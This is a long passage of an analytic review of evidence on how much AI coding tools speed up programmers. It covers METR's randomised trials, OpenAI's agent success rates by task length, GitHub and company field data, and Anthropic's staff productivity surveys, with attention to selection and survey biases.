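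The share of days with at least 24 hours of output has grown by a larger factor than the share with at least 12 hours. Most of this difference would arise even if AI raised everyone's output by the same factor, rather than helping most with the biggest jobs. If daily totals follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve), multiplying every total by about 1.8 would raise the share above 12 hours from 7% to 25%, as observed, and the share above 24 hours from about 1% to 5% or 6%. That would leave only two or three percentage points of the rise in the share above 24 hours unexplained.

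A day with 24 hours of work may also consist entirely of small pull requests, with no long task among them. The study therefore measures growth in output per day, which is at best indirect evidence about task length.

The estimated hours are only an upper bound on time saved because they measure new-task uplift. An engineer who spends an eight-hour day merging changes that would have taken 24 hours without AI has a new-task uplift of 3x, but the value uplift is probably lower. Longer contributions also aren't necessarily more valuable.

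The models' estimates are another source of uncertainty. The models ranked the pull requests in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, but on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Many days could therefore fall above or below the 24-hour line, depending on which model's estimates Epoch AI used. In a random sample of 20 pull requests, letting the models reason for longer changed the median estimate by about 10% and moved one pull request into another band. Giving the models the full changes and tools for reading files made almost no further difference.

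These checks show that the models' estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate. METR's comparison with human estimates doesn't settle this either, because METR's models were given whole working sessions and Epoch AI's were given only the results. A constant bias would shift every share in the table but leave the rise intact, whereas a bias that grew over time could distort the rise. For example, if AI makes code wordier, the models might count some of the extra code as work, even though Epoch AI told them to judge difficulty rather than size.

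### Success by task length at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how often agents succeed on tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. An AI classifier sorts the tasks by how long a person would need and judges the outcomes, leaving out uncertain ones. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several bands of task length, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

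In November OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) with a revised method. The next table shows the success rates without human intervention, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The uplift columns are rough estimates from the illustrative formula for single tasks, using OpenAI's failure rates instead of the assumed ones. They treat the two bands as three-hour and six-hour tasks.

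| Human time | Success, March | Success, October | Uplift, March | Uplift, October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.11x | 1.50x |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.02x | 1.31x |

On these assumptions, the longer tasks have less uplift in both months because their larger risk of failure outweighs the saving on instructions. However, their excess uplift grows faster in relative terms, from 0.02 to 0.31, compared with 0.11 to 0.50 on the shorter tasks. Tracking only the four-to-eight-hour tasks would therefore give a doubling time about half as long as tracking only the two-to-four-hour ones, within the same company and over the same seven months.

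The order could change if successes that needed intervention were included. When a researcher steps in once and the agent then finishes a six-hour task, most of the six hours may still be saved, but the attempt is entered in the table as saving no time. If more than half of successes in the longer band still needed help in October, total success there would exceed 70%. At 70%, uplift on a six-hour task would be 2.4x if interventions took no time. Uplift on shorter tasks would rise too, though probably by less, because OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

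Success varies more with the kind of work than with its length in these data. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. This 54-percentage-point gap is about five times the gap between the two length bands in October.

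OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is consistent with agents completing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, because OpenAI's definition covers well-defined tasks and doesn't specify how often the system must succeed.

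### Naam's critique of the benchmark trend

Naam's case against extrapolating METR's chart relies on internal figures like these, from OpenAI and from the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Naam compares the internal 80% horizons, 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, with horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. For models of matching capability, the inferred horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours. The ratios are much larger against the inferred horizon of the leading models on September 1, which was 26.7 hours. That horizon is 177 times Google's nine minutes and 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI, which in this comparison works out at about 12 minutes instead of 16. With the horizons in the AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 for OpenAI and 114 for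 Google.

Naam blames the way researchers build benchmarks. A computer must be able to score the results, so researchers choose clear-cut tasks over messy ones, even within software engineering. Naam thinks the forecasters should now revise their models, but does not fault them, since they had no internal data when they built the models.

In an addendum, Naam answers critics' objections that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

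The first objection has some force because the benchmark side of the ratio is very uncertain. The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is twelve times the bottom, and Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central figure literally. An error of that size could greatly shrink the gap or widen it further. The second objection matters less for the ratios of 33 and 41 because they compare internal work with benchmarks for models of the same capability. If Anthropic's models are better, its horizons on internal work and on benchmarks could both be longer, and the gap between them just as wide. Anthropic has not published comparable data, which Naam calls irresponsible.

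Impossible tasks could explain more than they seem to. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible, perhaps because the request contains a mistake. To reach 80% success overall, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the rest. Assume its success on those follows Hilton's curve, *H*/(*H* + *t*), where *t* is task length and *H* is the 50% horizon without impossible tasks. The 80% horizon then falls from *H*/4 to *H*/16, although the agent is just as capable. The 50% horizon falls by only about 30%. METR's suite should contain few impossible tasks, because its task lengths come mostly from people who succeeded.

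Familiarity with the project could explain another large part of the gap. METR measures task length by how long newcomers take, and on METR's own code they took at least five times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the project, its estimate for the same task will be much shorter than METR's. A fivefold allowance for familiarity and the fourfold one for impossible tasks would together explain a factor of 20 out of 33. Both allowances are guesses, and the classifier's estimates of human time may be too high or too low.

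A gap this large makes the benchmark horizon a bad number for forecasters to put into a formula for uplift on everyday work. It doesn't necessarily mean that METR mismeasured its own tasks, because METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all kinds of paid work.

Naam's other claim, that the internal horizon is growing much more slowly than the trend predicts, depends on the chosen success rate. Fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two length bands, again as three-hour and six-hour tasks, gives these horizons:

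| | March | October | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure for 80% success is close to Naam's 16 minutes. The 50% horizon grew almost four times as fast because success rose more, relative to its starting point, on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length. Two length bands are not much to base a curve on, and every horizon in the table except the last 50% one is much shorter than the tasks that OpenAI's figures describe. Still, the same agents can show slow growth at 80% success and fast growth at 50%. The slow figure may be more relevant to uplift, since programmers gain most from tasks that AI usually gets right.

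Other evidence also suggests that length doesn't fully capture a task's difficulty. In METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that requires judgment and can't be checked automatically. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on that model, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it was automating some components of the work with people still involved. That finding is consistent with a horizon of nine minutes, but also with a longer horizon at a company where a shortage of computing power limits research.

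### Why chosen tasks mislead

Programmers decide which tasks to give to AI, and they have more reason to be careful with long ones. If AI fails on a ten-minute task, the programmer has lost a few minutes. If it fails on an eight-hour task, review alone can take most of an hour, so it makes sense to delegate one only when success looks likely. The long tasks in records of AI use will therefore be skewed towards those where AI was likely to succeed, while the short tasks will be fairly typical.

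A hypothetical programmer has 20 tasks that would each take eight hours by hand. AI would reduce the time to two hours each for five of them, such as rewriting a program that already has good tests, but increase it to ten hours each for the other 15. The programmer knows which tasks AI would speed up and uses it only for those five.

| How someone measures uplift on the eight-hour tasks | Result |
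| --- | --- |
| Records of the tasks done with AI | 4x |
| The programmer's total time on all 20 tasks, compared with no AI | 1.23x |
| A trial that randomly assigns AI across all 20 tasks | 1x |
| A trial from which the programmer withholds the best five | 0.8x |

All four results describe the same programmer and the same assistant. If AI gave a 1.5x uplift on every short task, the usage records would show uplift rising with task length from 1.5x to 4x, while the programmer's real gain would fall from 1.5x to 1.23x. A randomised trial removes the bias in the records, but it measures the effect of AI even on tasks for which a sensible person would not use it. It is also biased in the opposite direction if developers keep out the tasks best suited to AI, as many did in METR's later trial.

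Selection also changes over time, which makes trends hard to interpret. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The increase shows that people were trying longer tasks, and it may well reflect better models, but it does not show how many of those requests succeeded or how much time they saved. The number of active users also grew more than fivefold in the same period, fastest outside software development, so the group of users at the end differed from the group at the start.

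OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better choices of what to delegate could explain part of the rise in success. Suppose a researcher delegates only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and writing serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring rises from 20% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises by 11 percentage points even if the agents don't improve. That equals the whole difference between OpenAI's two length bands in October. The use of agents for monitoring at OpenAI rose notably between January and August.

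Delegating harder tasks has the opposite effect. A researcher who finds that agents now handle most two-hour tasks may start giving them harder ones. The success rate can then stay flat even as the agents improve and save more time. This could partly explain the slow growth that Naam found at 80% success.

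## What controlled trials and field data show over time

In 2022 the best-known coding assistant completed lines of code. By 2026 assistants were carrying out whole tasks, some of them days long. If the productivity gain rises with the length of task AI can handle, later studies should find much larger gains than earlier ones, and several do. But a careful trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed programmers down, and the follow-up trial had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

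### The first trials

GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, suggested code as the programmer typed. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2023), programmers with Copilot wrote a basic web server in 56% less time than those without it, an uplift of 2.3x. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three company experiments covering 4,867 developers and found that Copilot raised the number of tasks they completed by 26%. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21% (1.27x), again with a wide interval. Becker and colleagues criticize these designs because a simple web server probably resembles a lot of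 the code in an AI model's training data, and a count of completed tasks can rise just because people split their work into smaller pieces.

### METR's early-2025 trial

METR designed its first trial to avoid both problems. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and paid them $150 an hour. The trial had four steps:

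1. Each developer listed real jobs that their own project needed, such as bug fixes and new features. METR asked for jobs of up to two hours, or longer ones broken into parts.
2. The developer estimated how long each job would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that job.
4. The developer did the work, submitted it for review, made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported the total time.

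The developers defined each job before the coin toss, so having AI could not change which jobs they counted. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 jobs, 136 of them with AI allowed. After adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each job to be, the jobs with AI allowed took 19% longer than the others, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Without that adjustment, the estimated slowdown would have been 34%, because slightly harder jobs happened to be randomly assigned to the AI group.

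Almost everyone had expected the opposite, and the developers still believed it afterwards:

| | Change in time | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 1.64x |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61x |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 1.32x |
| The developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

The developers overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5, even after many hours with the tools. They were much better at judging which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

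Becker and colleagues investigated 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and only 4% waiting for it. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Inexperience with Cursor is a less likely cause, since developers showed no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The sample is too small to determine how much any one cause contributed.

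The developers' familiarity with their code also helps explain how AI could slow them down despite the time horizons of models in early 2025. METR found that newcomers to its own code took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, a two-hour job for these developers would have taken a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, far beyond any model's horizon at the time. If a two-hour horizon is divided by the same ratio, the illustrative formula for single tasks gives an uplift of 0.92x to 1.03x on a two-hour job, which is within or close to the measured range of 0.72x to 0.98x.

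In preliminary tests, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a job right but left out documentation or important tests, or didn't follow the project's formatting rules. These projects had high standards, so a maintainer would have had to finish the job. Becker and colleagues expected larger gains on small new projects and in unfamiliar code, and thought better models might soon speed up even these developers.

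### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, including some smaller and newer projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and warned that the data were unreliable.

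| Group | Change in time with AI | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Both of the later intervals are consistent with no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) pools both groups and estimates the time saving of about 6% mentioned above.

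The change between the trials is slightly clearer than either later result. If the ten returning developers were typical of the original 16 and the two estimates are independent, uplift rose by a factor of 1.45, with an interval of about 1.05 to 2. However, *Modelling Variation in the METR Uplift Study*, a reanalysis of the first trial, suggests that repeating that trial could give very different results even if AI had not changed.

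METR's main concern is that the trial missed the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. More developers now said they would not want to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users did not take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% did not submit some of their tasks. One told METR (2026) that they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it, so the trial could not record that tenfold speedup.

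METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose a developer values an hour at *W* dollars, METR pays *p* dollars an hour, and AI speeds up a job by a factor of *u*. The developer can do the job with AI outside the study for no pay, or submit it, earn the fee and accept a 50% chance of having to do it by hand. Someone who cares only about time and money will submit the job if

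u < (W + p)/(W − p)

or if the pay is at least as high as the value they put on their time. A developer who values an hour at $100 would submit every job at the old rate. At the new rate, the same developer would hold back every job that AI speeds up more than threefold. METR thinks the pay cut probably contributed, but that higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

Under these conditions, better AI can lower the measured uplift. Suppose AI gives this developer a 1.2x speedup on half of the work and 2x on the other half, and a new model raises the 2x to 6x. The developer's real uplift rises from 1.5x to 2x, but the trial's estimate falls from 1.5x to 1.2x because the developer now keeps the 6x tasks out of the trial. A series of such trials could therefore show no growth, or even a decline, while the real uplift was rising.

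Some developers also ran agents in parallel or worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long each task had taken. If an agent takes an hour and the developer attends to it for 20 minutes, recording the whole hour makes the developer's time on the task look three times as long as it was. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up mainly on the hardest tasks, the completed ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. The quality of the finished work also sometimes differed.

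METR judged these other problems less severe. It concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound. It also concluded that AI was likely speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much more.

### Comparing one model with the next

In METR's fixed-task pilot of November 2026, Fable 5 gave a 1.8x speed-up over Opus 4.6. The pilot avoids the refusals because every participant gets an AI model. METR chose the tasks, so participants could not withhold any. The eight-hour limit applied to active human time, which should also reduce the problem of timing people who do other things while an agent runs.

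Without an AI-free group, the pilot cannot show how much either model helps. Suppose the 1.8x applied to all of a person's work. The growth in excess uplift would still depend on the uplift that person already had from Opus 4.6:

| Uplift with Opus 4.6 | Uplift with Fable 5 | Doublings of excess uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2x | 2.2x | 2.5 |
| 1.5x | 2.7x | 1.8 |
| 3x | 5.4x | 1.1 |
| 10x | 18x | 0.9 |

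To estimate a doubling time, a forecaster would need to take the starting uplift from another source, and the estimate could vary almost threefold depending on the source chosen.

The task was also well suited to AI, since participants could test every idea for speeding up the training script by running it. The 1.8x figure measures time saved, not how much better the Fable 5 group's final scripts were. Progress on this kind of work often slows over time, so if the Opus 4.6 group improved little in its last few hours, a slightly better model could match its result much sooner. Repeating the pilot with each new model would show whether the gains are growing, as long as the task did not become too easy.

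### Three generations of tools on GitHub

Field data cover many more people and a longer period. Demirer and colleagues compare autocomplete, agents that work while the developer watches, and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active non-adopter, using the non-adopter's record from exactly one year earlier so that hidden AI use would not distort the comparison. The next table gives the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

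| Output | Autocomplete (2022) | Supervised agents (2025) | Autonomous agents (2025) | All three together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9x |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3x |

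Supervised agents had about three times the effect of autocomplete on commits and twice the effect on releases. Measured output rose as the tools took on larger tasks, but the output that reached users rose much less than the number of lines of code.

Excess output also grew more slowly than time horizons. From autocomplete alone to all three tools together, the excess doubled 2.8 times for lines of code, 2.3 times for commits and 1.6 times for releases. These measurements are about three years apart, so the doubling times are roughly 13, 16 and 23 months. At seven months per doubling, horizons would have doubled about five times in that time.

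These doubling times are very rough because the last column of the table adds up effects on different people. Autocomplete adopters averaged 18 commits a week before adoption, while agent adopters averaged about six. It would also be reasonable to compound the percentages instead of adding them, which would give 3.3x for commits instead of 2.8x.

Casual programmers account for much of the average increase in commits. Demirer and colleagues averaged each person's percentage change, so going from one commit to two counts as much as going from 100 to 200. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active quarter. For the most active quarter, adding the effects of all three tools gives a multiplier of 1.9x. That figure is probably a better guide to professional programmers, the group forecasters care about.

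People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To check for this bias, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. After people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits rose by a lasting 23%, and Docker may have caused some of that rise. Even if the whole rise came from the timing of adoption, a similar bias would explain only about a fifth of the 109% effect for supervised agents. It could explain much more of the smaller effects, including the one on releases.

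The clearest evidence that better models increased output comes from people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their extra commits levelled off while they had Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Practice with the tool would not explain a sudden rise at that point. Early autocomplete users also had months of practice, but their model did not change, and the size of the effect stayed the same.

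Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain between code and releases by applying the CES formula at each stage, with the previous stage's output and a fixed amount of human effort as inputs. The autocomplete data fit best with a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output and an elasticity of 0.25. With these values, even unlimited code would multiply the number of files changed by only 1.59. Applying the formula at each later stage gives multipliers of 1.32 for commits, 1.20 for pull requests, 1.14 for projects and 1.09 for releases.

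Autocomplete had already come close to that last limit. If the model is right, agents must increase releases more than autocomplete did because they also help with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests. Future gains would then depend more on how much of the remaining work AI takes over than on how much code it writes. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and the true limits are probably higher, because developers who save time on coding can spend some of it on review.

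The gains shrink again between release and use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Some apps may be poor, and others may be hard to find among so many.

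Other field data show much smaller effects on output. *Who is using AI to code? (2025)* estimates that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024 and had raised programmers' quarterly output by 3.6%. Those gains went to experienced programmers, whereas Cui and colleagues found that less experienced ones gained more.

### Review as the bottleneck

Public GitHub projects leave out most commercial software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies 718 companies, with about 700,000 workers, from January 2021 to March 2026. Its data come from a service that tracks the companies' engineers' code, assigned tasks and calendars. The companies adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilots took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton use the differences in adoption dates to estimate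 what each company would have produced without AI.

| Output | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Completed work items | no significant change | no significant change, at most +12% |

The assistants had a statistically significant effect only on commits, while all three of the agents' effects on code were significant. A work item counts as complete when its code goes into use. Chen and Stratton found no change in the time engineers would be expected to need for a work item, which suggests that growth in the size of the items isn't hiding a real gain.

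After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This could be because the code was worse or because reviewers had more of it than they could handle. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

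The effects on code are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a company that adopted AI, including people who never used it. If half the engineers used agents and the others' output did not change, a 20% average rise in commits would mean an average rise of 40% among users. The 12% limit on completed work is also an average that includes non-users, so it does not rule out a larger gain for regular users.

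A trial outside the software industry found a similar gap between starting work and finishing it. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes how the company gave two months of Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted a coding agent. Over six months, they started 14% more data-based projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, so an increase may still come later.

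The trial measures the effect of offering access, which is smaller than the effect of using an agent because many people in the control group used AI anyway. For data analysis, 35% of the control group used AI, compared with 42% of those with free access. The trial has so far found no increase in papers. Anthropic also surveyed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents. They produced more research than those who had not, but that comparison alone doesn't show that agents made them more productive.

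### The estimates side by side

The table converts the main results to multiples. Where a result counts code or projects, the multiple measures growth in output, which may differ from how much faster people worked.

| Study and date | Tool | Population | Outcome | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Copilot | Programmers in an experiment | Time to write a simple web server | 2.3x |
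| Cui and colleagues, from 2022 | Copilot | 4,867 company developers | Tasks completed | 1.26x |
| Demirer and colleagues, 2022 | Autocomplete | GitHub adopters | Commits; releases | 1.36x; 1.10x |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | Google's AI features | 96 Google engineers | Time on one complex task | 1.27x |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Mostly Cursor with Claude | 16 experienced developers | Time on their own jobs | 0.84x |
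| Demirer and colleagues, 2025 | Supervised agents | GitHub adopters | Commits; releases | 2.09x; 1.20x |
| METR, late 2025 | Latest AI tools | 10 returning developers; 47 new ones | Time on their own jobs | 1.22x; 1.04x |
| Chen and Stratton, to March 2026 | Agents | 718 companies | Pull requests; completed work | 1.23x; at most 1.12x |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Code | 400 social scientists | Projects started; papers | 1.14x; no increase |
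| METR, November 2026 | Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6 | Participants in a pilot | Time to match a fixed result | 1.8x over Opus 4.6 |

The rows do not form a time series. Between 2023 and early 2025, the speedup in studies that timed people fell from 2.3x to 1.27x to 0.84x as the tasks became harder for AI, moving from a simple web server to jobs in large projects that the developers had known for years. Later rows also differ in what they count and what they compare AI with. Commits and pull requests can include work that nobody would have done by hand, and most people who adopted agents in 2025 had probably already used autocomplete or a chatbot.

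Comparisons within a study remove some of these differences, and they mostly show gains rising over time. Uplift rose from 0.84x for the original group in METR's first trial to 1.22x for the developers who returned for its second. On GitHub and inside companies, agents raised code output more than earlier tools did. None of these comparisons gives a usable doubling time for excess uplift. METR's excess uplift starts below zero, so a doubling time can't be calculated from it. Chen and Stratton's estimated effect on pull requests rises from 0.05 with assistants to 0.23 with agents, or about 2.2 doublings, but the 0.05 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and a true value closer to zero would mean more doublings.

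## What AI companies report about their own staff

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much more productive AI makes them, usually around the release of a new model. Their answers are the closest thing to a series of uplift measurements from a leading AI company, and forecasters use them to estimate a doubling time. However, the respondents, the questions and the type of average have changed over time.

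### Anthropic's 2025 study

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when its best models were Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Of these, 68 answered a post in the company's internal chat channels. The other 64 were among 207 people on 20 teams whom the company messaged directly, a response rate of 31%.

On average, respondents estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive, and that it had made them 20% more productive a year earlier. They used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier.

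Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* chose from bands such as "20-40% more done in the same time" rather than giving a number. The top band was anything above 100%, so someone working five times as fast would have given the same answer as someone working slightly more than twice as fast. Since 14% of respondents chose the top band, the average depends on the value Anthropic assigned to it. Each extra 100 percentage points in that value would add 14 points to the average. The bands are also coarse for the earlier date, when a band was as wide as the reported gain.

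The same people answered for both dates, which is an advantage of this design. But the earlier figure relies on memory, and anyone who had joined Anthropic within the year was comparing two different jobs. The form also began by asking for the respondent's name, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may have led staff to inflate their answers. It also acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply. For example, if the 143 people who ignored the direct message had gained 25% on average, and those who answered had gained 50%, the average for all 207 would be 33%.

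Some of the gain also came from new kinds of work. Respondents said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work, or about 16% of all their work, would not have happened otherwise. If this new work were worth nothing, the 1.5x gain would fall to about 1.26x. That is a worst case, because the new work included tests and documentation as well as nice-to-have dashboards.

The reported gain came more from higher output than from time saved. Some people spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, mainly because they had to debug and clean up its code. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

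Anthropic also compared records of its staff's Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. On average, the longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Reported uplift rose while Claude was working alone for longer stretches, which is consistent with longer tasks bringing larger gains. Staff becoming more practiced with the tool could also have produced this pattern.

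### The estimates in the system cards

The later figures come mostly from Anthropic's system cards for its models. For Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, the median estimate among heavy users of Claude Code was 1.25x. For Opus 4.5, two months later, power users' estimates had a median of 2x and a mean above 3x. In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 people about Opus 4.6. Their estimates ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x and a mean of 2.5x. Anthropic described these results as more modest than those of its earlier surveys, which had focused on superusers.

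In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its technical staff's estimates of their productivity gain from Mythos Preview varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×" compared with no AI at all. It did not give the number of respondents or the wording of the question. The same card describes a separate survey of 18 people about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

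A geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers, and very high answers raise it less than they raise an ordinary mean. If nine people report 2x and one reports 13x, the geometric mean is 2.4x and the ordinary mean is 3.1x. The geometric mean for Opus 4.6 must therefore have been below its ordinary mean of 2.5x, so comparing that 2.5x with the geometric mean of 4x for Mythos Preview understates the increase.

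Anthropic did not publish a staff multiple for its next two leading models. It mentioned internal measures of research acceleration in the system card for Mythos 5 but did not release them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from July, explains that these measures combine direct productivity estimates with data on usage and output, and that the company publishes little about them for competitive reasons. Overall, the card reports that AI sped up well-scoped tasks substantially and helped more with engineering than with research judgment.

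*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. That figure appears to describe the pace of research, so it does not continue the series. The most recent staff figure is informal. Cotra reported in November that Anthropic employees say they get about 12x from the company's internal models.

| Date | Main model | Respondents | Reported uplift |
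| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024, recalled a year later | Not specified | 132 engineers and researchers | Average 1.2x |
| August 2025 | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | The same 132 | Average 1.5x |
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | Heavy Claude Code users | Median 1.25x |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Power users | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 16 staff, a broader group | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
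| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Technical staff, number not published | Geometric mean about 4x |
| November 2026 | Internal models | Staff, informally | About 12x |

The figures rise strongly overall, but not steadily. Heavy users with a newer model reported less uplift in September 2025 than a broad group had reported a month earlier. This may be partly because one figure is a median and the other an average. The median then stayed at 2x between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although METR's time horizon estimate rose from about five hours to about 12.

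A change of respondents could explain that plateau. Suppose a new model raises uplift from 2x to 3x for power users and from 1.5x to 2x for everyone else. A company that surveys power users before the release and everyone else after it will record 2x both times, even though uplift rose for both groups. The opposite change in respondents could make uplift appear to grow when it had not. Since Anthropic did not describe the sample for Mythos Preview, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise from 2x to 4x came from better AI.

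### Other companies and METR's survey

OpenAI's success rates for its agents and Google's overall judgment about acceleration do not convert into a staff multiple.

METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 is a better comparison because it used the same wording for each date. METR asked how much AI changed the value of their work, and the median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x as a forecast for March 2027. The 2025 figure relies on memory, as Anthropic's 2024 figure does. In date order, the two surveys give 1.2x for August 2024 (Anthropic), 1.3x for March 2025 (METR), 1.5x for August 2025 (Anthropic) and 2x for March 2026 (METR). This rise is smoother and slower than the one in the system cards, although the two surveys' respondents had different jobs and answered different questions.

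METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates. They presumably knew that developers in METR's first trial had overestimated their uplift, which may have made them cautious. AI may also have helped less with their work. Records of their coding sessions don't show which explanation is right, because METR regards the time savings it estimated from them as only a soft upper bound on true uplift.

### Reasons to expect overestimates

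The developers in METR's first trial estimated a speedup factor about 1.5 times the actual one. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, the 1.5x speedup they reported in August 2025 would mean no gain, 2x would mean 1.3x, and 4x would mean 2.7x. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from other people using much better models. But people probably find it harder to imagine working without AI when they haven't done so for a year or more.

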